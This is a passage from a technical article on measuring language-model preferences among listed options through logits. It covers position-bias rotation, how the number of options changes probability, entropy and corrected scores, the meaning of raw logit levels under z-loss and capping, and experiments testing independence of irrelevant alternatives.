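One method is to rotate the options in a small sample of questions, average the model's prior for each option position across that sample, and divide the single reading of every other question by these averages. With logits, which are on a logarithmic scale, this means subtracting the priors. Suppose a model gives tasks A, B and C logits of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.9, and the priors on the same scale are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.8. Subtracting the priors leaves 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, so the model prefers B although A had the highest logit.

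Fully rotating 1,000 four-option questions takes 4,000 prompts. Estimating the priors from 50 rotated questions and running the other 950 once each takes 1,150. The priors transferred reasonably well between school and university subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. But a prior for A and B has no entries for C to J, and A's advantage over B may be different in a longer list, so each option count needs its own prior.

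Zhang and colleagues estimate the prior without rotation, from each label's average probability over many inputs. This assumes that the content favors every label about equally often. The correction slightly improved accuracy on the two 20-option tasks, but on a separate set of 46,320 decisions it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0%. Most of the drop came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.6%. Always giving each of those questions its most common answer would have been right 73.6% of the time, so the model's tendency to favor one answer was probably justified, and the correction treated it as bias.

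The same mistake could occur in a preference study. If a model would rather not do most of the tasks on a list, "No" has a high average probability, and dividing by that average removes real reluctance from the results. With lettered options, randomising the order prevents this, because no letter then gets more than its share of attractive tasks.

### What rotation leaves behind

If the bias were only a fixed bonus for each position, reversing a 20-option list would change nothing after rotation. Zhang (2026) explains in a separate paper, *IJev*, that reversal can still change the result because rotation keeps the circular order of the options. In the three-task table, the spreadsheet always follows the poem, counting the top of the list as following the bottom, so no rotation produces the order poem, essay, spreadsheet.

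The *K*! possible orders of a list divide into (*K* − 1)! cyclic classes, each containing *K* rotations. With two options there is one class, with three there are two, and with ten there are 362,880. Averaging over rotations covers only one class, which is determined by the order in which the researcher first wrote the list.

The class wouldn't matter if each option's score depended only on its content and its place. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) found in *Consider, Then Choose* that the arrangement of the other options matters too. They first asked a model about each of 20 options separately and identified the three it rated highest. They then shuffled only the other 17, so the top three kept their letters and places. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, nearly as many as shuffling the whole list (17.8%). For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%. A bonus for the top three's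 places can't explain these changes. One of the other 17 could have won by moving to a favored place, but the model had given those options almost no probability when it judged them separately.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this influence by preventing the model from attending to one option while it processed another. On an 18-option task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary rotation and 9.2% with the options isolated. Guessing would score 5.6%. The model evidently needs to compare the options to choose well.

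Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff that makes the original order of the options irrelevant. It asks a yes-or-no question about each option alone, then keeps the highest-scoring options, taking at least three and as many as it needs to reach 99% of the probability. It sorts these by score and rotates only them. The researchers tested Runoff with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on five sets of questions with 3 to 20 options. Shuffling the list changed 18.6% of answers from a single reading, 9.3% of answers after ordinary rotation, and none with Runoff.

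IJev also starts by sorting the options by their separate scores, but it keeps all of them. It rotates the sorted list, sorts again by the result, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds before averaging. Shuffling the options never changed its answers either. For 20 options, 20 rounds take 400 prompts, plus 20 for the initial scores.

Bias can remain even when the rate is zero. Both methods replace the researcher's order with their own, and sorting the options alphabetically would also make the original order irrelevant. Huang and colleagues tried a version of Runoff that listed the leading options once, in order of score. Shuffling changed none of its answers, but its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 69.0% for the full method, probably because position bias always helped the same leading option. Zhang similarly notes that, with a fixed starting order, the result no longer depends on the input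 but still depends on the cyclic class.

Runoff is also unsuitable for studying how the option count affects the gaps. It usually compares only three or four options, so its gaps for a ten-option prompt come from a shorter list. This is fine for a program that needs only one decision.

Running complete rotations from several random starting orders is a simpler way to measure gaps. Each start picks a cyclic class at random, so the mean corrected gap estimates the average over all orders, and the spread across starts shows how much the gap depends on the class. With ten options, five starts take 50 prompts. If the poem's corrected leads over the spreadsheet are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 nats, the mean is 0.5 nats with a standard error of about 0.13.

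### Order dependence and the number of options

Huang and colleagues also measured how order dependence changes with the option count. They took 300 questions from each of the banking and newsgroup tasks and listed the right answer with the first *K* − 1 wrong ones from a fixed random sequence. The questions therefore stayed the same as the lists grew. These are the shares of answers that changed when they shuffled the list, averaged over Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B:

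| Options | Single reading | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 8.0% |

The first row may exaggerate the growth, because randomly shuffling two options leaves their order unchanged half the time. With four options, only one of the 24 possible shuffles does so, so this can't account for the rise from 4 options to 20. The 0.3% after rotation should be exactly zero, since both orders lead to the same two prompts. Small numerical differences between runs may be responsible.

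Huang and colleagues attribute the growth to uncertainty. They counted Qwen3-8B as uncertain about a question if its top option had less than 90% of the probability when the model judged the options separately. The share of such questions rose from 7% with two options to 24% with 20. In the 20-option lists, shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when this probability was below 80%, but only 7% when it was at least 99.9%. The probabilities from the lettered lists were a poor guide to this uncertainty, because the top option averaged at least 93% even on the uncertain questions.

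The table also gives only limited evidence about logit gaps. A small bias can change the top answer when the leading options have similar logits, which happens more often in longer lists. The share of changed answers could therefore grow with list length even if the bias stayed the same in nats.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared lists of 4 to 32 options in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, but they treat those comparisons as descriptive because the longer lists belonged to different questions. In their main experiment, they asked each of 1,700 questions eight times with the options in their original order, and also in eight different orders, including the original. Twelve open models designed to choose from a supplied list gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on 91.9% to 100% of questions. Yet on 23.2% to 64.2% of the questions they first answered correctly,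 these models gave a wrong answer in at least one other order. Getting the same answer from a repeated prompt is therefore no evidence that the order doesn't matter.

Comparisons between a two-option prompt and a ten-option prompt are affected because the uncorrected error can differ between them. Suppose the poem's true lead over the spreadsheet is 0.5 nats in both. In the short prompt the tasks are labeled A and B, and the bias adds 1.5 to the gap. In the long prompt they are labeled C and H, and the bias subtracts 0.4. The raw gaps are 2.0 and 0.1, so adding the other eight tasks seems to have removed almost all of the poem's lead. Correcting only the short prompt would still leave 0.5 against 0.1. Both prompts need rotation, and the long one also needs several starting orders, because its corrected gap can still depend on the cyclic class. These corrections are needed before a remaining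 difference is good evidence that the added options changed the odds between the poem and the spreadsheet.

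## How the option count changes each score by arithmetic alone

Suppose rotation has removed all label and position bias, and adding eight tasks to the list has not changed the odds between the poem and the spreadsheet. Most of the scores that researchers report would still change, some rising and others falling, even though the model's preference between the two tasks is the same.

We can isolate the effect of arithmetic by imagining a model in which the logit gap between any two options stays the same whatever else the prompt lists. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Real models violate it to varying degrees, but it is a useful baseline. If changing the number of options changes a score for this model, a similar change in a real study is no evidence that preferences changed.

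Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, set out two equivalent forms of the condition, which go back to the work of Duncan Luce in the 1950s. In one form, the odds between two options are the same in every option set that contains both. The other form is Luce's choice axiom. If *B* is a smaller set of options inside a larger set *A*, the probability of choosing option *a* from the larger set is

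$$p(a, A) = p(a, B)\,p(B, A)$$

Suppose a model given ten options picks either the poem or the spreadsheet with probability 0.407. If it picks the poem with probability 0.818 when those are the only two options, it must pick the poem from the full list with probability 0.407 × 0.818, or 0.33.

Luce also proved that, if every option has some chance of being chosen, the condition holds exactly when each option can be assigned a fixed number so that, in every set, a softmax over the numbers of the options in that set gives their choice probabilities. A language model always applies a softmax, but this guarantees the condition only within one prompt. A longer prompt produces new logits, and the difference between the poem's logit and the spreadsheet's may change. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat stable odds across prompts as something to test.

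### A favourite that is always 1.5 nats ahead

Let the poem's logit be *g* = 1.5 nats above the logit of every other task on the list, and let the option count *K* go from 2 to 10. Only the gaps matter here, so we can set every rival's logit to 0 and the poem's to *g*. The renormalised option probability of the poem is then

$$p = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + K - 1}$$

The poem's probability falls as *K* grows because each new rival adds 1 to the denominator.

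Some scores try to adjust for this. One is the poem's logit minus the mean logit of all the options. The mean is *g*/*K*, since only the poem's logit isn't zero, so the score is

$$g - \frac{g}{K} = g\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

Another is the logarithm of the poem's probability divided by the probability of picking it by chance, which is 1/*K*:

$$\ln(pK) = g - \ln\frac{e^{g} + K - 1}{K}$$

| Score for the poem | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
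|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised option probability, *p* | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Logit minus the mean option logit | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Log of probability over chance, ln(*pK*) | 0.49 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Logit gap to any one rival | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A reader would conclude from the first row alone that the model liked the poem less in longer lists, and from the second or third that it liked the poem more. Subtracting chance instead of dividing by it gives scores that rise and then fall (0.32, 0.36 and 0.23).

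The second and third scores rise because each compares the poem with an average that includes the poem itself. For ln(*pK*), the average is of the exponentiated logits. The poem is half of the options in the shortest list and a tenth of them in the longest, so the average increasingly reflects the rivals alone. Both scores approach 1.5 as the list grows. In a two-option prompt, ln(*pK*) cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, even if the model is certain to choose the poem.

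Adding options can also lower the total probability of tokens outside the options, which is used to check whether the model is answering at all. In the original example, those tokens had a combined logit 1.5 nats below the spreadsheet's. If that stays the same while eight more tasks join the list, their probability falls from 0.039 to 0.016. The absolute drop is larger when the model often refuses. For example, a probability of 0.50 with two tasks falls to 0.29 with ten, although the odds between refusing and picking the poem haven't changed. A fixed limit on this probability is therefore easier to meet with a longer list.

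### Correcting for the number of rivals

The most direct solution is to report the logit gap between the poem and one rival that appears in both prompts. A researcher who has only the poem's probability, or who wants one number for its standing in the whole list, can instead correct the log odds for the number of rivals.

The odds of the poem against everything else are *p*/(1 − *p*). The softmax denominator cancels from this ratio, so its logarithm is

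$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_{\text{poem}} - \ln\sum_{j \neq \text{poem}} e^{z_j}$$

The sum has *K* − 1 terms. Adding ln(*K* − 1) turns it into an average:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(K-1) = z_{\text{poem}} - \ln\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq \text{poem}} e^{z_j}\right)$$

The corrected score is the poem's logit minus the logarithm of the average of its rivals' exponentiated logits. In the example, the log odds are 1.50, 0.81 and −0.70 for 2, 3 and 10 options. Adding corrections of 0, 0.69 and 2.20 gives a corrected score of 1.50 each time.

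It stays at 1.50 only because the new tasks are exactly as attractive as the spreadsheet. The next table starts with the poem and the spreadsheet and adds eight tasks that vary in attractiveness. Its last column shows entropy, the next measure.

| Option set | *p* | Corrected score | Gap to the spreadsheet | Entropy / ln *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem and spreadsheet only | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
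| Eight more tasks, 1.5 nats below the poem | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Eight more tasks, 4 nats below | 0.73 | 3.19 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| Eight more tasks, 0.5 nats below | 0.16 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0.98 |

Adding weak tasks more than doubles the corrected score, and adding strong ones cuts it by more than half. Neither change is evidence about the poem or the spreadsheet. The correction removes the effect of the number of competing tasks, but the score still depends on which tasks are included.

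When Song and Park compared CommonsenseQA questions with four and five options, Llama-3 8B's average top probability fell from 0.945 to 0.873. If the fifth option had been about as strong as the average of the other wrong ones, the odds would have fallen by a quarter and the probability only to 0.928. Most of the drop must therefore come from an unusually strong fifth option or a change in the gaps between logits. For the other two models, the option count explains nearly all of the change. Gemma-2 9B's corrected score was 4.99 with four options and 5.01 with five, and Qwen-2.5 7B's was 5.51 and 5.57. These figures are rough because they come from average probabilities, and the log odds of an average probability generally differ from the average log odds.

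Choosing the rivals at random from one large pool makes their strength similar in short and long lists, but the corrected score still changes somewhat with the number of rivals. Suppose the tasks in the pool are on average 1.5 nats below the poem, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 nat. With one rival, the corrected score is the gap to that rival, which averages 1.5 nats over many prompts. With very many rivals, the score approaches 1.0 nats. It falls because the average of the exponentials gives extra weight to the strongest rivals, which a long list nearly always includes and a list with one rival usually doesn't. For a normal distribution, this puts the logarithm of that average half the variance, or 0.5 nats, above the rivals' mean.

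If the logits of all the options are available, we can avoid this drift by subtracting the plain mean of the rivals' logits from the chosen option's logit. This is the same as multiplying the second score in the first table by *K*/(*K* − 1), which changes 0.75, 1.00 and 1.35 to 1.5 each. If the rivals are drawn at random from the same pool, the expected score is the same for every option count.

### Entropy and its maximum

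Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and larger when the probability is more spread out:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is highest when all *K* options have equal probability. Each option then contributes (1/*K*) ln *K*, for a total of ln *K*. Longer lists can therefore have higher entropy, and researchers often divide by ln *K* to get a score between 0 and 1.

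For the poem with its constant lead, the entropy works out as

$$H = \ln(e^{g} + K - 1) - g\,p$$

The entropy is 0.48 for two options, 0.83 for three and 2.10 for ten. Dividing by ln *K* gives 0.69, 0.76 and 0.91. The normalised score still makes the model look less decided in longer lists, even though it favours the poem over each rival by the same amount. Dividing by ln *K* makes the scores comparable only when the model is completely indifferent, because the result is then 1 for every list.

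The direction of the change also depends on which tasks are added. In the table above, adding eight weak tasks raises the entropy from 0.48 to 0.99 but lowers the normalised entropy from 0.69 to 0.43, because the maximum possible entropy grows by a larger factor than the entropy does. By the normalised score, the model looks more decided only because the list now contains eight tasks it rarely picks.

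Song and Park use a version that leaves out the top option, renormalises the probabilities of the others and divides their entropy by log(*K* − 1). This measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread among the other options. In the poem example, where the other options are equally probable, it is 1 for every list of three or more. It is undefined for two options because only one other option remains and log 1 is zero, so it can't compare a pair with a longer list.

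When Song and Park went from four options to five, the average of this score rose from 0.390 to 0.604 for Llama, fell from 0.754 to 0.725 for Gemma and stayed at 0.320 for Qwen. Gemma's score fell too little to support their suggestion that the fifth option received negligible residual probability (the probability left over from the top answer). If the fifth option had received none and the other shares had stayed the same, the entropy would not have changed, but the divisor would have risen from log 3 to log 4, lowering Gemma's score to about 0.60 and Qwen's to about 0.25. Gemma's score fell much less than that and Qwen's did not fall, so the residual probability must have become more spread out in both models, probably because the fifth option took some of it. A normalised score can therefore stay the same even when the distribution has changed.

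### The top score in a longer list

These calculations all use the score of one named option, the poem. Many studies instead report the score of whichever option comes first, which adds another effect of the option count.

Suppose a model has no preference among the options, but each option's score contains noise, such as an effect of its wording or a bias that rotation didn't remove. If the noise for each option is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 nat, any option chosen in advance has an expected score of zero. The highest score is usually above zero, because it is the largest of several draws.

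For two options with scores *a* and *b*, the higher score is (*a* + *b*)/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2. The first part averages zero. The difference *a* − *b* has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size is 2/√π, and half of that is 1/√π, or 0.56. For *K* options, the expected top score is

$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the density of the noise at *x*, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one draw falls below *x*. One of the *K* options scores *x*, and all the others have to score less.

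| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected top score | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| Expected second score | −0.56 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Expected lead of the top option | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The favourite's apparent lead over the average option grows with the length of the list, reaching 1.54 nats with ten options, even though the model has no preferences. Its lead over the second option shrinks, because a longer list is more likely to have two options with similarly high noise at the top. A study of this model could therefore report that preferences get stronger or weaker in longer lists, depending on which score it used. Halving the noise's standard deviation to 0.5 nats halves all of these figures.

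The ln(*K* − 1) correction doesn't remove this effect, because it adjusts for the number of rivals but not for how the favourite was picked. One solution is to name the option in advance. Another is to find the favourite with half of the wordings and orders, then measure its score with the other half. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the favourite's expected score in the second half is zero for every option count. Rerunning the same prompt would not help, because it would produce the same logits and the same favourite.

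### Whether the level of a raw logit means anything

The gaps between the imaginary model's logits are constant, but the raw logits can still rise or fall together from one prompt to the next. Treating the poem's raw logit as a measure of how much the model likes the poem, independent of its rivals, would avoid the problems above, but whether we can do this depends on what determines the level of the logits.

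Most of a language model's training uses cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that came next. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows why this loss does not depend on the logits' overall level. Its gradient for each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. In the original example, if A is correct, the gradient is −0.214 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.039 for all other tokens combined. The gradients always sum to zero, so cross-entropy does not push all the logits up or down together.

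A token's logit is the dot product of its output embedding and the model's final internal state for the prompt. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that the mean logit over the vocabulary is therefore the dot product of the mean embedding and that internal state, so it can vary with the prompt. Subtracting the mean embedding from every token's embedding makes the mean logit zero for every prompt without changing any probabilities.

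This could reverse a comparison between prompts. Suppose the poem's logit is 21.0 in a short prompt with a mean logit of 3.0, and 17.0 in a long prompt with a mean logit of −2.0. Centring changes the poem's logits to 18.0 and 19.0 respectively, but leaves the model's output probabilities the same. Someone who read the logits as a measure of preference would conclude that the model likes the poem more in the short prompt before centring, and more in the long prompt afterwards.

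The level of the logits isn't arbitrary in practice, because developers often control it. Very large logits increase rounding errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The token with the higher logit should have a probability of 0.142, but if 128.5 is rounded to 128, it gets 0.091. Logits can also drift during training. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced a failure in which they became very negative towards the end of training.

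The usual remedy is z-loss, which Google used for its PaLM model. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_z = \lambda\,(\ln Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

*Z* is the denominator of the softmax, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.0001. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes the same penalty with the same coefficient. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the penalty but not the cross-entropy, so the penalty pushes ln *Z* towards zero.

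But a token's raw logit is its log-probability plus ln *Z*. If a training penalty held ln *Z* at exactly zero in every prompt, the raw logit would equal the log-probability, which depends on the option count. With the gaps from the original example, the poem's raw logit would be −0.24 with two options and −1.12 with ten. The penalty would make the level consistent, but the raw logit still wouldn't measure how much the model likes the poem on its own.

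The penalty is weak. If ln *Z* is 3 in some prompt, the penalty is only 0.0009, although a difference of 3 nats is twice the poem's lead. Cross-entropy doesn't counteract the penalty, so over a long training run it may still bring the average ln *Z* close to zero, but it does little to correct ln *Z* precisely in each prompt. Raw levels are even harder to compare across models because developers penalize different quantities. According to Stollenwerk and colleagues, Baichuan 2 penalized the largest logit instead of ln *Z*.

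### What the maximum logit predicted

Plaut and colleagues found in 2024 that the raw logit of a chat model's chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right. The October version of their study tested 14 models on 21,407 questions from five multiple-choice tests, with two wordings of the instructions, for 599,396 prompts in all. Each model wrote a short reply, and the researchers recorded the probability of the first answer letter in it and, for the 12 open models only, its raw logit.

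They then measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, separately for every model, test and wording. Among the more accurate models, the raw logit did clearly better than chance in 78 of 80 cases, and the probability did in 99 of 100. Among the four weakest models, the raw logit did so in 15 of 40 cases and the probability in 20 of 40. On average, the raw logit worked best on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science (67.2%, where 50% is chance), and worst on WinoGrande, which asks what a word in an ambiguous sentence refers to (54.5%). The probability did better than the raw logit on all five tests.

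The researchers also let models decline to answer when a score was below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 questions with known answers. Right answers earned one point and wrong answers lost two. On a scale where 100 is a perfect result, Llama 3 70B improved from 35.2 to 42.4 with the raw logit and to 46.5 with the probability. SOLAR 10.7B improved from 1.5 to 13.8 with the raw logit, but only to 9.4 with the probability.

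A revision in March 2025 extended the study to 15 models and 642,210 prompts and again found both scores useful for deciding when to decline to answer. Several later studies of model confidence use quantities computed after the softmax, which cancels the overall level of the logits. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares six such signals, including entropy, the top probability and the difference between the top two probabilities. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses the output distribution to decide when a model should try a question again. Even the "logit-based" confidence in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

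A score that the options don't have to share can still be useful. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) argues that the top probability is a poor measure of the risk of a wrong answer, because two correct answers have to split the probability, so neither can be close to 1 even if the model has learned both perfectly. The poem's probability is limited in the same way when the list includes another task that the model likes equally well.

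The raw logit's success in the experiments by Plaut and colleagues is partly expected, since the raw logit is the log-probability plus ln *Z*. Adding ln *Z* helped most clearly for SOLAR, where the raw logit scored 65.2% and the probability 59.9%, so the level of SOLAR's logits probably carried some information about correctness.

This supports using raw logits to rank similar prompts for one model when there is an outcome to check them against, but not comparing the poem's raw logit in a two-option prompt with its raw logit in a ten-option one. Plaut and colleagues calculated every result within a single test, so they never ranked a two-option question from WinoGrande against a four-option question from MMLU. A longer list also changes the length and content of the prompt, either of which could change the level of the logits. And a preference study has no answer key to show whether a higher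 level means that the model likes the poem more.

### Capped logits

Some models put a limit on their logits, which affects the gaps as well as the level. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe the version in Gemma 2, which replaces each logit $z$ with

$$c\,\tanh(z/c), \qquad c = 30$$

The cap hardly changes small logits but compresses large ones towards 30 or −30. If the poem and the spreadsheet have logits of 21.0 and 19.5, the cap lowers them to 18.1 and 17.2, and the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.98 nats. If their logits are 6.0 and 4.5, the cap lowers them to 5.92 and 4.47, and the gap is still 1.45 nats.

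In a model that caps its logits this way, adding the same amount to every logit before the cap changes the probabilities. If a longer prompt raises all the logits, the gap between the poem and the spreadsheet after the cap will shrink even though the gap before it is the same. If utility corresponds to the logits before the cap, the scale factor $\kappa$ is smaller when those logits are high than when they are low, and Buchanan and Foster's assumption of a constant $\kappa$ fails. The logits after the cap determine the model's choices, so they are the ones to record. Someone who calculates logits directly from the internal state and the output embeddings has to apply the cap as well, or the gaps will be too large.

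## How adding options changes the model's own ranking and gaps

In real models, the gap between two tasks changes when the prompt lists more of them, unlike in the imaginary model from the last section, where the gap between the poem and the spreadsheet stayed the same. Adding one option that a model almost never picks can move the gap between two others by a few tenths of a nat in some models and by more than two nats in others. The addition often changes how far one option leads, and less often which one leads.

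### Ignoring an option and deleting it

Within one prompt, the softmax guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so the odds between the poem and the spreadsheet depend only on their two logits, not on the logit of an essay listed beside them. Deleting the essay from the prompt can change those odds, because the network then computes new logits from a different text.

With *w* for a label's output embedding and *h* for the model's final internal state, the gap between two labels is

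$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot h$$

The embeddings $w_A$ and $w_B$ are fixed, so if the longer prompt changes the state from *h* to *h′*, the gap between A and B changes by $(w_A - w_B)\cdot(h' - h)$. The gap stays the same only if the change in state is perpendicular to the difference between the two embeddings, and ordinary next-token training has no term that requires this. The instructions usually change too, because "reply with A or B only" has to become "reply with A, B or C only".

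In most language models, the processing of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding an option at the end of the list therefore can't change how the model processes the earlier options, but it can still change the model's state at the answer position. Adding an option at the top can change how the model processes everything after it.

### A third portfolio worse than both

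Buchanan and Foster tested IIA on choices that have no right answer. They measured the gap between two portfolios, then added a third with a lower expected return and higher risk than either. In human experiments, adding an option that is clearly worse than only one of the others can make people more likely to choose that one. A portfolio worse than both doesn't obviously favour either.

After correcting for position, they converted the absolute change in the gap to an index the same way as for identical options, so an index of 1 means the odds did not change. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures and are again lower limits on the average change.

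| Model | Average index | Change in gap, at least | In points of expected return, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 nats | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 nats | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 nats | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 nats | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 nats | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 nats | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 nats | 1.8 |

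Gemma 4 is the least stable model by the index and Llama 3.1 8B the most stable, but their order reverses when stability is measured in points of return. Gemma 4's gaps are large throughout, so 2.7 nats corresponds to less than two points of return. Llama's gaps are so small that 0.16 nats corresponds to about four points. A low index may therefore reflect a large scale factor more than an unstable preference.

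Scale is only part of the explanation, though. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, with scale factors of 1, 2 and 4. The index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496, which corresponds to changes of at least 0.10, 0.29 and 1.1 nats. Quadrupling the scale multiplied the change by about eleven.

The other five models ran on company servers, and their indices ranged from 0.301 for GPT-4o to 0.802 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the researchers had to estimate the odds from repeated answers. Sampling error inflates absolute changes, so those indices are probably somewhat too low. The index varied less across prompt wordings than across models. Across three wordings, it stayed between 0.12 and 0.28 for Gemma 4 and between 0.84 and 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

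The same models did well on tests of the order of their preferences. In every pair where one portfolio had a better return and a lower risk, all twelve gave that portfolio the higher probability. When one portfolio improved step by step from worse than a reference to better, the gap crossed zero as it should. Between 85.7% and 100% of the sets of three pairwise choices that implied a ranking were free of cycles. Buchanan and Foster conclude that unstable gaps affect choices only near indifference.

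### From two options to 255

The portfolio experiment stopped at three options. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, went up to 255, but with a different kind of model and question. They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. In 299,463 calls, they asked it to sort bank customers' messages, other requests and news stories into categories. These questions have right answers, so the researchers tracked the gap between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. For the measurements of size, they used the 647 questions where both answers had at least 5% of the probability.

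Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, by about 0.1 nats, and this noise alone would make any two lists look different. To remove it, the researchers ran every list twice. If *d* is the change in the gap when an option joins the list, and $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the differences between repeated runs of the shorter and the longer list, they calculated

$$y = d^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}$$

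The expected value of *d*² is the square of the true change plus the noise variance of each list. A difference between two repeats contains its list's noise twice, so half of its square has the same expected value as that list's noise variance. The subtraction therefore leaves the true change squared, and the square root of the average *y* gives its typical size, whichever way it went. For the banking messages and the other requests, these were the results:

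| Option added to the first two | Typical size of the change | Average change towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A topic from another field | 0.20–0.23 nats | +0.05 |
| A random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 nats | +0.03 |
| A label similar to the right answer | 0.26–0.31 nats | +0.01 |
| A label similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 nats | +0.10 |
| A paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 nats | +0.36 |

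Even a news topic added to a question about banking moved the gap by 0.2 nats, although it took at most 0.1% of the probability, which could hardly explain the change. The changes were also larger when the similar options came first in the list, where a label similar to the wrong answer moved the gap by 0.18 nats on average instead of 0.10.

The changes grew with every doubling of the list. When the list was padded with unrelated options, the typical change was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When it was padded with other labels from the same set until they ran out, the typical changes at those lengths were 0.26, 0.54 and 0.80. If the poem led the spreadsheet by 1.5 nats in a pair, a one-nat change would lower the poem's share of their combined probability to 62% or raise it to 92%.

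A fixed correction would not solve this, because the changes differed between questions. At 255 options the average change was −0.31 nats, towards the wrong answer. Subtracting that average from every gap would only reduce the typical error from 1.02 nats to $\sqrt{1.02^2 - 0.31^2}$, or 0.97 nats.

Rajput and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, with all the options in its prompt. Adding one option typically changed its gap by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than it changed Jev's. Of their tests, this is the closest to reading logits from a prompt, but they scored the words of each option instead of a letter. The model was also small and not trained for conversation, and it chose correctly on only 54.9% of the contested pairs. This result may therefore overstate the effect in a good chat model with lettered options.

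### Adding a copy

Some violations of IIA are sensible. The economist Gérard Debreu made this point in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and transport economists usually explain it with buses. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. If the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, as IIA requires, each of the three options gets a third, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. Most people would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to share the rest.

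Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, from 1972, gives the answer people expect. The chooser picks a feature, discards the options that lack it, and repeats this with other features until one option is left. Two copies have the same features, so they survive or drop out together, and a copy takes share only from its twin. Here are the two predictions when a prompt with the poem and the spreadsheet gains an exact copy of the spreadsheet task:

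| | Before | After, under Luce's axiom | After, under elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the poem | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Probability of each spreadsheet task | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Gap from the poem to one spreadsheet task | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.19 |
| Gap from the poem to both together | 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.50 |

Luce's axiom predicts that the gap to one task stays constant, while elimination by aspects predicts that the gap to both tasks combined stays constant. Their predictions for each gap differ by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

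Jev's behaviour was between the two. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's average probability barely fell, from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom predicts about 0.49. The two wrong wordings together received 0.360, of which the paraphrase received 0.124, or about a third. The gap between the right answer and the original wrong answer grew by 0.37 nats, roughly half of ln 2, while the gap between the right answer and both wrong wordings combined shrank by 0.11 nats.

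The researchers take the unequal split as a sign that Jev treats a paraphrase as only a partial substitute. It could also mean that Jev scored some wordings higher than others, since a paraphrase isn't an exact copy. On a quarter of the questions, the paraphrase scored higher than the original. The right answer's probability is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the two wordings divide their share. That probability fits elimination by aspects much better than it fits Luce's axiom.

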